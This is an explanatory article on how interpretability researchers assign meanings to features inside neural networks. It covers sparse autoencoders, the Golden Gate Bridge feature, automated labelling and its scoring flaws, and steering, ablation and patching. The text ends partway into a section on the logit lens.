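# How interpretability researchers assign concepts and beliefs to the internal features of neural networks

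## What does it mean for part of a network to represent something?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, what a trained neural network is doing. Engineers design how a network learns but do not choose what it learns, and a finished language model contains billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. Mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, studies those internal numbers as well as the model's outputs. Its findings are often claims about meaning, such as that one part of a network represents the Golden Gate Bridge or that another represents an error in a computer program. Judging such a claim requires some idea of what the parts are and what a part must do to count as representing something.

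### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input, and they vary from one input to the next. A list of *d* activations is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a *d*-dimensional space called the activation space.

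Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector, one for each token position, that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "Bridge" can pick up the fact that "Golden Gate" came before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), which houses the neurons, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component overwrites the stream; each adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, with $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$:

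$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream at any layer is the sum of the original token vectors and everything the layers have written so far. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through this stream, so it is a convenient place to look for representations.

### From neurons to directions

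The single neuron is the obvious thing to interpret, and sometimes that works. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter changes it. Most neurons in language models respond less selectively. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, inspected a random sample of 50 neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they were typically active in several unrelated contexts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

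The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose a task requires a network to track many more properties than its activation space has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so the properties cannot each have a perpendicular axis. But it has room for many more directions that are *nearly* perpendicular, which can be good enough. For example, suppose two directions of length one have an inner product of 0.1 (exactly perpendicular directions would have 0). If the first is present at strength 5, a reading along the second gives a faint false signal of 0.5. This crosstalk stays manageable as long as few directions are present at once. In this arrangement, each direction runs across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many directions, so a neuron examined alone seems to respond to a mix of unrelated properties.

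Researchers therefore turned to directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes a concept as a direction $\phi$ in activation space. The inner product $\phi^\top h$ then measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation vector $h$, and adding $\phi$ to $h$ should shift the network's behaviour accordingly. The residual stream provides a further reason not to rely on single coordinates. No operation there singles out the axes, so one could rotate them all without changing the computation.

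Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons to represent each feature separately. They also cite several studies of representations that no single direction captures, and they treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the directions exist, somebody still has to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has many more units than the activation vector has dimensions, and it rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. Given an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder computes a strength for each unit *i*:

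$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The decoder then adds up the units' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large sample of activations:

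$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The squared term penalises a poor copy. The sum penalises activity and drives most of the strengths to exactly zero. It includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A Top-*k* SAE, for instance, keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Every unit has two vectors. The encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, with its constant, determines which inputs make the unit active, and the decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is what the unit contributes to the reconstruction.

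Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On a typical token, fewer than 300 units were active, which for the largest SAE is fewer than one in a hundred thousand. The units were easier to interpret than neurons and mostly did not duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the units sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the unit.

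The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and in the largest SAE roughly 65% of the units were dead, meaning that none of ten million sample tokens activated them. The outcome also depends on the experimenter's choices. A larger SAE may split one unit into several narrower ones, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers have no principled basis for saying which version is right, and doubt that there has to be a single right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that the network's variables are sparse and linear. Training an SAE therefore produces units that may represent something, but does not show that they do.

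### Vehicle and content

These units are called "features", but researchers use the word inconsistently. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) place features inside the network ("Features are connected by weights"), but also mention neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for things in the image, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but occasionally use it for a direction in activation space.

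Philosophers of mind distinguish between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what that state represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a direction in the residual stream and the content a bridge in California. The word "feature" is clearest when it refers only to the vehicle. A feature is then an internal unit, usually a direction, to which researchers try to assign a meaning.

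Researchers ask two questions about representation, and each needs different evidence. The first is which parts of the network do the representing (the vehicles), such as neurons or directions, in early layers or late ones. The second is what those parts represent (their contents), such as dogs or merely fluffy things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps with the first question by producing a numbered list of directions, but it doesn't label what they represent. Contents also vary in kind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as that of the Golden Gate Bridge, from propositions, such as that the bridge is large, and from attitudes, such as belief, that a system may have towards propositions.

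"Representation" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it often means any intermediate activation, and in that sense every network trivially has representations. To say that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge is to make a stronger claim, that the feature stands for the bridge and that its standing for the bridge helps explain what the network does.

### Three conditions

What would earn a state that stricter description? Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and fits them to language models. Her set-up cuts a model in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input into an activation vector, and the downstream part turns that vector into an output. The pattern of activations across all the inputs of a task represents a property of those inputs if:

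- the activations bear information about the property (Information);
- the system uses that information to perform the task (Use);
- an activation vector could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input (Misrepresentation).

One of Harding's invented cases shows why all three conditions seem to matter. A model labels the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state carries information about parts of speech (Information), the model's verdict depends on that state (Use), and the state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun (Misrepresentation). Information and Use help explain a model's successes, and Misrepresentation is meant to explain its failures. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks that rival theories can adapt,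 and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

The Information test is too easy to pass. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, point out that a person's heart rate would represent excitement if this were the only test. The test also doesn't pick out a single content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one simultaneously carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture. The test also leaves no room for error. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual scene will reach to the wrong side for a cup, although their visual states carry exactly as much information about the cup's position as before. Baker and colleagues also add a step between Information and Use, which asks whether the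 information is in a usable format. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but further processing has to make it explicit before it can be read off easily.

Misrepresentation is the contested condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps Information and a version of Use, which requires the state to play a causal role in the mechanisms behind behaviour related to its content. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing plant, but nobody's navigation depends on the ink, so the map does not represent it. The paper drops Misrepresentation because error and failure do not always occur together. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly will still work for a driver who stays on the highways.

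The example is a good objection to any theory that equates misrepresenting with failing, but Harding doesn't quite hold that view. She says that misrepresentation typically, though not always, makes performance worse. The faulty map also misrepresents, so it can hardly show that something could represent without being able to get anything wrong. The paper also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, whereas a map of Toronto helps to explain trips between any two points in the city. This objection has more force for SAE features, because researchers find them by scanning all kinds of text and expect a label to hold across all of it.

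Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate the conditions as experiments. To test Information, researchers train a probe (a simple classifier) to read the property off the activations. To test Use, they remove the information and see whether performance drops. To test Misrepresentation, they patch activations from an input that has the property into the processing of an input that lacks it, and see whether the model becomes predictably more likely to treat the second input as having the property.

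### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Information and Use correspond roughly to the two things interpretability researchers do most, which are looking at what triggers a unit and changing the unit to see what happens. Templeton and colleagues did both with unit 31,164,353 of their largest SAE.

Nearly all of the feature's strongest triggers were references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, scored about a thousand triggers from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match), and the strong ones fitted the label well. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, so it doesn't merely track an English phrase. These results are weaker evidence that the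 feature is active *whenever* the bridge comes up, which the researchers found much harder to measure. They also picked this feature for its simple interpretation, so it is weak evidence about the other 34 million.

The researchers then intervened, holding the feature at ten times its highest recorded activation while Sonnet answered questions, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had based the label on text where the feature was active but ran this test on prompts that did not otherwise activate it, so the result was not guaranteed to match the label.

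Different kinds of evidence support different claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider a model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations in a layer predict refusal, one can decode refusal from that layer, but the layer may not produce it, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the layer does have an effect under the conditions tested, but it may not be *the* mechanism, and the effect may vanish on new prompts. The same caution applies to the bridge experiment, which set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside its recorded range. The experiment shows what later layers do when this direction is made extremely strong, while Use concerns what the model draws on in its ordinary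 work. Removing the feature tests that more directly.

Another feature from the same study is a clearer example of misrepresentation. It was active on computer functions that add numbers. The researchers forced it on while Sonnet processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and Sonnet's output described the function as returning a sum and gave the answer as 3. The downstream layers treated the input as though it had a property it lacked, much as the patching test requires. But the researchers induced this error, so it does not show which of the model's unforced responses are mistakes.

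The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activated on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks, though more weakly than on the bridge itself. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons. The strength of the activation might reflect confidence that the bridge is present, or closeness to a central example. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) might have separated the directions badly, or neighbouring directions might interfere. Or the label might be slightly wrong. They were not very concerned, because the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. But these explanations differ on whether the model made a mistake. If the activation reflects confidence, a weak response to a different bridge is a tentative mistake by the model. If the SAE separated the directions badly, the model may not have made a mistake. If the label is wrong, the feature never stood for just the one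 bridge. Knowing which inputs activate the feature isn't enough to choose among these explanations, and theories of misrepresentation disagree about how to choose.

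## How are features labelled from the inputs that trigger them?

Researchers tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature in several ways, but the SAE it comes from has 34 million units, too many to test each one as thoroughly. Language models therefore write most labels from samples of text that activate a feature, and other language models check the labels. A label's reliability depends on which samples the first model saw and how the second model tested the label.

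### From neurons to SAE features

The method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), which used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The researchers showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation beside each token, and asked for a short description of the neuron. Then they gave GPT-4 the description without the activations and had it guess how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage. A description scored higher the more closely the guesses tracked the real activations.

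OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. OpenAI also listed some limits that still apply. A description of a neuron's triggers leaves out what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because it only summarises a correlation. Leo Gao, a colleague of Bills, found a neuron for "don't stop" and noticed that GPT-4's labels were too broad, a problem researchers still struggle to measure.

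### The pipeline step by step

Labelling an SAE feature today takes the same basic steps:

1. Run the model over a large collection of text (a corpus) and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. Cut out the passages in which the feature is active, and sort them by how strong the activation gets.
3. Choose a few dozen of them to serve as evidence.
4. Show these to a language model, the *explainer*, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common. Its answer is the label.
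5. Give the label, without the evidence, to a *scorer*, usually another language model, and have it predict where the feature is active in new passages.

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open-source version of this pipeline for SAE features. In one of its examples the marked tokens are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", from which a reader could easily write the label "idioms". EleutherAI also tried asking the explainer to reason step by step, and giving it extra information about the feature. Neither clearly helped, and the explainers tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

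The label depends heavily on which passages are chosen in step 3, because the explainer can only generalise from the passages it is given. When EleutherAI gave it only the strongest triggers, it wrote narrow labels that failed on weaker ones. Labels worked better when the sample covered the whole range of activation. (Whether weak triggers should count towards a feature's meaning at all is a separate question, covered later.) Many researchers now sample by activation strength. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, divided each feature's activating passages into four groups, from weakest to strongest, and took five from each. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, combined the strongest triggers with examples from each level of activation. They also included random passages on which the feature was inactive, to show the explainer what the label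 should exclude.

Some newer systems repeat the labelling steps. Bills and colleagues had already found that labels scored better if GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples, received the neuron's responses to them and revised its description. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that refines its description of a feature over several rounds. DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, including those used to describe the feature's effects, while a single label from EleutherAI's pipeline takes about a thousand.

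### How a label earns its score

Bills and colleagues' test is called *simulation*. The scorer reads the label and predicts an activation for every token in the test passages. If $a_t$ is the real activation at token *t*, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{\hat{a}}$ are their averages over all the tokens, the score is the correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

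A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it. The predictions don't have to be the right size, because doubling all of them leaves *r* unchanged.

*Detection* is simpler. The scorer reads whole passages and says for each one whether the feature is active somewhere in it. EleutherAI tests each label on fifty active passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and twenty random inactive ones. Since the two groups differ in size, the usual score is balanced accuracy:

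$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r^{+} + r^{-}\right)$$

where $r^{+}$ is the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and $r^{-}$ is the share of inactive passages that it rejects. Guessing earns 0.5. Detection needs fewer than 800 tokens of prompt for five test passages, while simulation needs about 24,000. A variant called *fuzzing* marks some tokens in each passage and asks whether the marked ones fit the label.

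A label such as "text" matches every input, so it correctly includes all the inputs that activate the feature ($r^{+} = 1$) but correctly excludes none of those that don't ($r^{-} = 0$). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares, is 0.5. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives such labels a lower score by using the harmonic mean, $2r^{+}r^{-}/(r^{+}+r^{-})$, which is zero whenever either share is zero.

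All of these scores depend on the scorer as well as the label. In their survey of labelling methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out that when a language model does the predicting, it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good description or just the model's skill at spotting patterns.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

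EleutherAI illustrates two ways a label can go wrong, using the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 passages in a corpus of a million contain "stop", and that it follows "don't" in 60 of them, "won't" in 40 and something else in 900. The feature is then active in 100 passages.

We can treat a label as a prediction of where the feature will be active. The label's *precision* is the share of passages matching the label in which the feature is active. Its *recall* is the share of passages activating the feature that match the label. Suppose a feature is active in 100 passages, 60 where "stop" follows "don't" and 40 where it follows "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" matches 1,000 passages, including all 100, so its recall is 100% but its precision is only 10%. The label "'stop' after 'don't'"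 matches only the 60 passages with "don't", so its precision is 100% but its recall is 60%.

Suppose we run a detection test with fifty active passages and fifty random inactive ones. Fewer than one in a thousand inactive passages contains "stop", so usually none of the fifty will. The broad label then fits every active passage and no inactive one, which gives it a perfect score, while the narrow label gets only 0.80. Now suppose we replace the random inactive passages with *hard negatives*, which are inactive passages that come close to triggering the feature. Here, those would be passages with "stop" in other contexts. The broad label wrongly fits all of them, so its score drops to the level of guessing.

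| Label | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy, random inactive passages | Balanced accuracy, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 10% | 100% | about 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two tests rank the faulty labels in opposite orders. According to EleutherAI, simulation also favours broad labels, because a scorer that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

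To find hard negatives automatically, EleutherAI used passages that activate other features whose decoder directions are close to that of the feature under test. The method did not yet properly handle features that are active together, so EleutherAI left its development to future work. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a strict test to Bills and colleagues' labels, taking each label to mean that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that fit it. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates.

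Kim and colleagues describe a feature that could easily be labelled too broadly. The feature, from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". It seemed to cover every such word except "state", which had its own feature. Someone who looked only at the first feature's triggers would label it "words beginning with 'sta'" and have no reason to suspect the exception. An expert noticed the exception by comparing the two features' triggers.

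The inputs that most strongly activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature show that its label has high recall for strong activations, but they don't show how precise the label is.

### Noise and shortcuts

Scores are only useful for comparing labels if they stay roughly the same when nothing about the feature has changed. To see whether they do, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, took about 250 features from each of two language models and varied one part of the pipeline at a time: the corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the label. For each change they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, a quantity called the intraclass correlation:

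$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score across runs. The ICC is near 1 when the differences between features' scores persist across runs, and near 0 when those differences are mostly noise.

Drawing a new sample of passages reduced the ICC for simulation to about zero in both models, and the ICC for detection to 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. The ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the label reduced reliability much less, with detection ICCs of 0.82 and 0.93, so detection scores do depend on what a label means. Fuzzing was unreliable even when the label was reworded.

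None of this shows up in the averages. Across four corpora, the smaller model's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. The type of SAE never accounted for more than 11% of the variance, and always accounted for less than the pipeline choices combined. Some sensitivity to the corpus is legitimate, since a feature for computer code ought to score differently on Wikipedia, but this doesn't justify differences between draws from the same corpus. We therefore learn rather little about a feature's label from a score of 0.9 on a single draw.

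This kind of study cannot find a flaw that affects every version of the pipeline, because such a flaw would add no variation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for such flaws by working out how well a simple rule could score without seeing the label. Its main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their labels and scores.

Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests can often be passed by counting the marked tokens, without reading the label. In the correct examples, the software marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. In the incorrect ones, it marks random tokens, and it sets their number by counting all the active tokens in the correct examples, including the weak ones. The incorrect examples therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A rule that accepts every example except those with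 the number of marks used in the incorrect ones reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 500 GPT-2 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to supply that number, but a version that used only the marks still reached 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

A predictor can score well in simulation without using a label. Most of Neuronpedia's activating passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long with the strongest activation in the middle, so a rule that always picks the middle token gets an average correlation of 0.73. For OpenAI's original neuron data, Chen calculated that a predictor that knows the average activation of each passage but nothing about individual tokens would have scored 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels.

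So a high score is possible without a good label, but the evidence suggests that language models mostly don't get their scores this way. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks didn't reveal the answer, and the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by 0.001. Chen also ran simulation on passages cut at random points, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. The average correlation was 0.331 when Jev was given the real labels and 0.013 after Chen shuffled the labels between features, which is good evidence that the labels carry information about the features. Chen didn't find that the shortcuts had distorted the ranking of features, but the test for this was weak, since it failed to detect a deliberately planted shortcut in any of 200 trials.

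Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it is higher than the score of the best rule that ignores the label, and a shuffled label's score is not. This seems right to me as a minimum standard for anyone reporting these scores.

### Would a random direction get a good label?

Even an accurate label might describe a unit that has little to do with how the network works. To test this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that were partly fixed at random values or kept close to them. They trained both kinds on Gemma 2 2B and took 200 features from each. GPT-4o mini labelled each feature from up to 15 of its strongest triggers, and a second copy used the label to sort 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 random ones that didn't. It sorted 90% of the passages correctly with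 labels for ordinary features, and 88% with labels for features from the most successful random baseline. In that baseline, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (identical directions have 1, perpendicular ones 0).

This baseline is not completely random. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have one of about 0.6 with some other direction that training favours, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training could also adjust the encoder, which determines when a unit is active, and a label written from triggers describes when the unit is active. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder vectors at random values instead, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore weakens the inference from "this unit has a clear label" to "this direction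 is one that the network itself uses", since units with mostly random decoder directions can have clear labels too. It gives little reason to think that labels misdescribe triggers. Chen cites a related finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights score close to SAEs trained on real transformers.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they built by combining 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, about 20 at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 units, enough for one per direction. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all from among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. All four still reconstructed 71% of the variance.

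Another reason for caution is that a feature could have an excellent label in one SAE and be missing from a second SAE trained from a different random start. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of a GPT-2 SAE by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in the second SAE. They traced this to one dominant direction in activation space, and setting that direction aside made most of the top features reappear. But across the models they tested, between 32% and 56% of all features still had no counterpart.

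### Where experts and scores disagree

The most direct check on a label is for somebody who knows the field to read the triggers. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool that helps experts do this for a large set of features and record what went wrong. It has five categories:

- *well-explained*: the label captures what the triggers share;
- *missed syntax*: the label omits a surface pattern, such as a common prefix;
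- *missed context*: the label omits a shared topic or tone;
- *noisy activation*: the triggers have no coherent pattern to describe;
- *incoherent splitting*: two features divide one concept arbitrarily, as with "sta" and "state".

Three experts used DECODE on 16,384 features from the Gemma 2 9B SAE. Each spent about two hours and made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand, which a classifier extended to the remaining features. An estimated 45% to 51% of the features were well explained, and another 43% to 46% were noisy. A better explainer would therefore not have helped with most of the failures, because there was no pattern to find.

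Kim and colleagues then compared the experts with a rule that relied on automated measures alone. On a reference set of 233 features, the rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well-explained and only 10% as noisy, while the experts identified 67% to 87% as noisy. A likely reason is that a vague label can score well when the inactive passages are random, as in the "stop" example.

These figures are rough. One author settled the reference judgements with help from a language model, and the classifier's extended judgements agreed poorly with them. The 58% also depends on the rule's pass mark, which Kim and colleagues had set to divide the features roughly in half. Experts can also be swayed by the labels they are checking. One of the three experts read the proposed descriptions before the triggers and later approved three features they had first rejected, which Kim and colleagues attributed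 to anchoring.

The noisy features matter more if they are active often. Suppose 99 features have labels scoring 0.9 and are each active on one token in 10,000, while one feature has a label scoring 0.1 and is active on one token in ten. The unweighted average is 0.89, but weighting each score by how often its feature is active lowers it to 0.17. Smith and colleagues recommend considering such weighting because the most frequently active features in their SAEs tended to have the worst labels.

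### The case for automated labels

Defenders of automated labelling can accept much of this. A high detection score, with the controls that Chen recommends, shows that a label separates a feature's triggers from ordinary text in the corpus tested. It does not show that the label would also separate them from hard negatives, which are similar texts that don't trigger the feature, or that the network uses the feature. But a label that only separates triggers from ordinary text is still useful if people can make correct predictions from it.

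Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, found that experts could usually predict from a label whether a unit would be active, at least with the best labels. They trained SAEs on the vectors that a medical search system uses to represent texts, and had a language model label the units. Five medical experts then read a label and a passage and judged whether the unit would be active. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages and correlated at 0.81 with the truth. In all three errors, they judged an active unit to be inactive. The units came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result supports trusting labels with high scores more than it supports trusting typical labels.

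The labels also worked on other collections of text, but less well. When a language model used them to predict feature activity, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual activity on new passages from the original collection, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections. EleutherAI found that language models and a human labeller wrote similar descriptions, although the human labelled only 35 features.

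Labels can also be defended as useful, whether or not they identify the network's true concepts. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. They could then correct the data directly, so their reading of the features didn't have to be exact. The team also found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than SAEs did, and it has scaled back its work on SAEs. It still considers them useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers can check by other means.

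A low score can also be misleading, because a feature's effect on the output may be easy to describe even when its triggers are not. EleutherAI found a feature in the small model Pythia whose triggers were function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. The explainer could not explain them until it was given the next words the feature made more likely: "she", "her" and "herself". A label based on triggers alone would have scored badly.

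## How are features labelled from their effects on the network?

A feature's effects can reveal a meaning that is hard to see in the inputs that activate it, as with the Pythia feature. Researchers measure these effects by changing the feature while the model runs, or predict them from the model's weights.

Most of these methods measure effects in *logits*, the scores a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary. At its last step, the model produces these scores by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

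### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, the stream $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer becomes

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where the experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$. The later layers carry on from the altered stream, and the experimenter compares the output with what the model produces otherwise. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With the feature turned up, it continued with coffee. Pushing along this direction is therefore enough to produce talk of coffee, at least on this prompt and at this strength.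 As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, steering leaves open whether the model relies on the direction in its ordinary work.

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a feature. The experimenter picks an input on which the feature is active and sets its strength $f_i$ to zero, which subtracts $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the stream and leaves everything else at that layer unchanged. If the prediction changes, the model was relying on the feature for that input. If the prediction stays the same, the model may still have been relying on the feature, because later parts of the network can compensate for its removal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work by McGrath and others in which later parts of a network, normally idle, made up for a part that the experimenters had removed.

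Ablation has also shown that a very active feature is not always very influential. Ronge and colleagues point to a footnote in Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which reports that a quick estimate of a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it much better than its activation did. This is a good reason not to rely on triggers alone when labelling features.

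Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Makelov and colleagues explain it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component, such as an MLP layer.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

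If it does, the component probably helps the model recall where a landmark is. Patching a whole component has an advantage over strong steering, because it uses values that the component really takes on some input. To test a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, researchers replace only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{h}_B' = \mathbf{h}_B + (\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

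Here $\mathbf{h}_A$ comes from the Eiffel Tower run and $\mathbf{h}_B$ from the Colosseum run. A successful patch supports a claim about what would have happened on this prompt. Joshi and colleagues stress that extending the claim to other prompts requires a model of how the parts of the network affect one another.

### Reading a label off the weights

Running such experiments on millions of features is expensive, and a cheaper method is to calculate a feature's effect directly. The *logit lens*, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips all the remaining layers and applies the model's last step to an intermediate residual stream:

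$$\text{logit lens}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h}))$$

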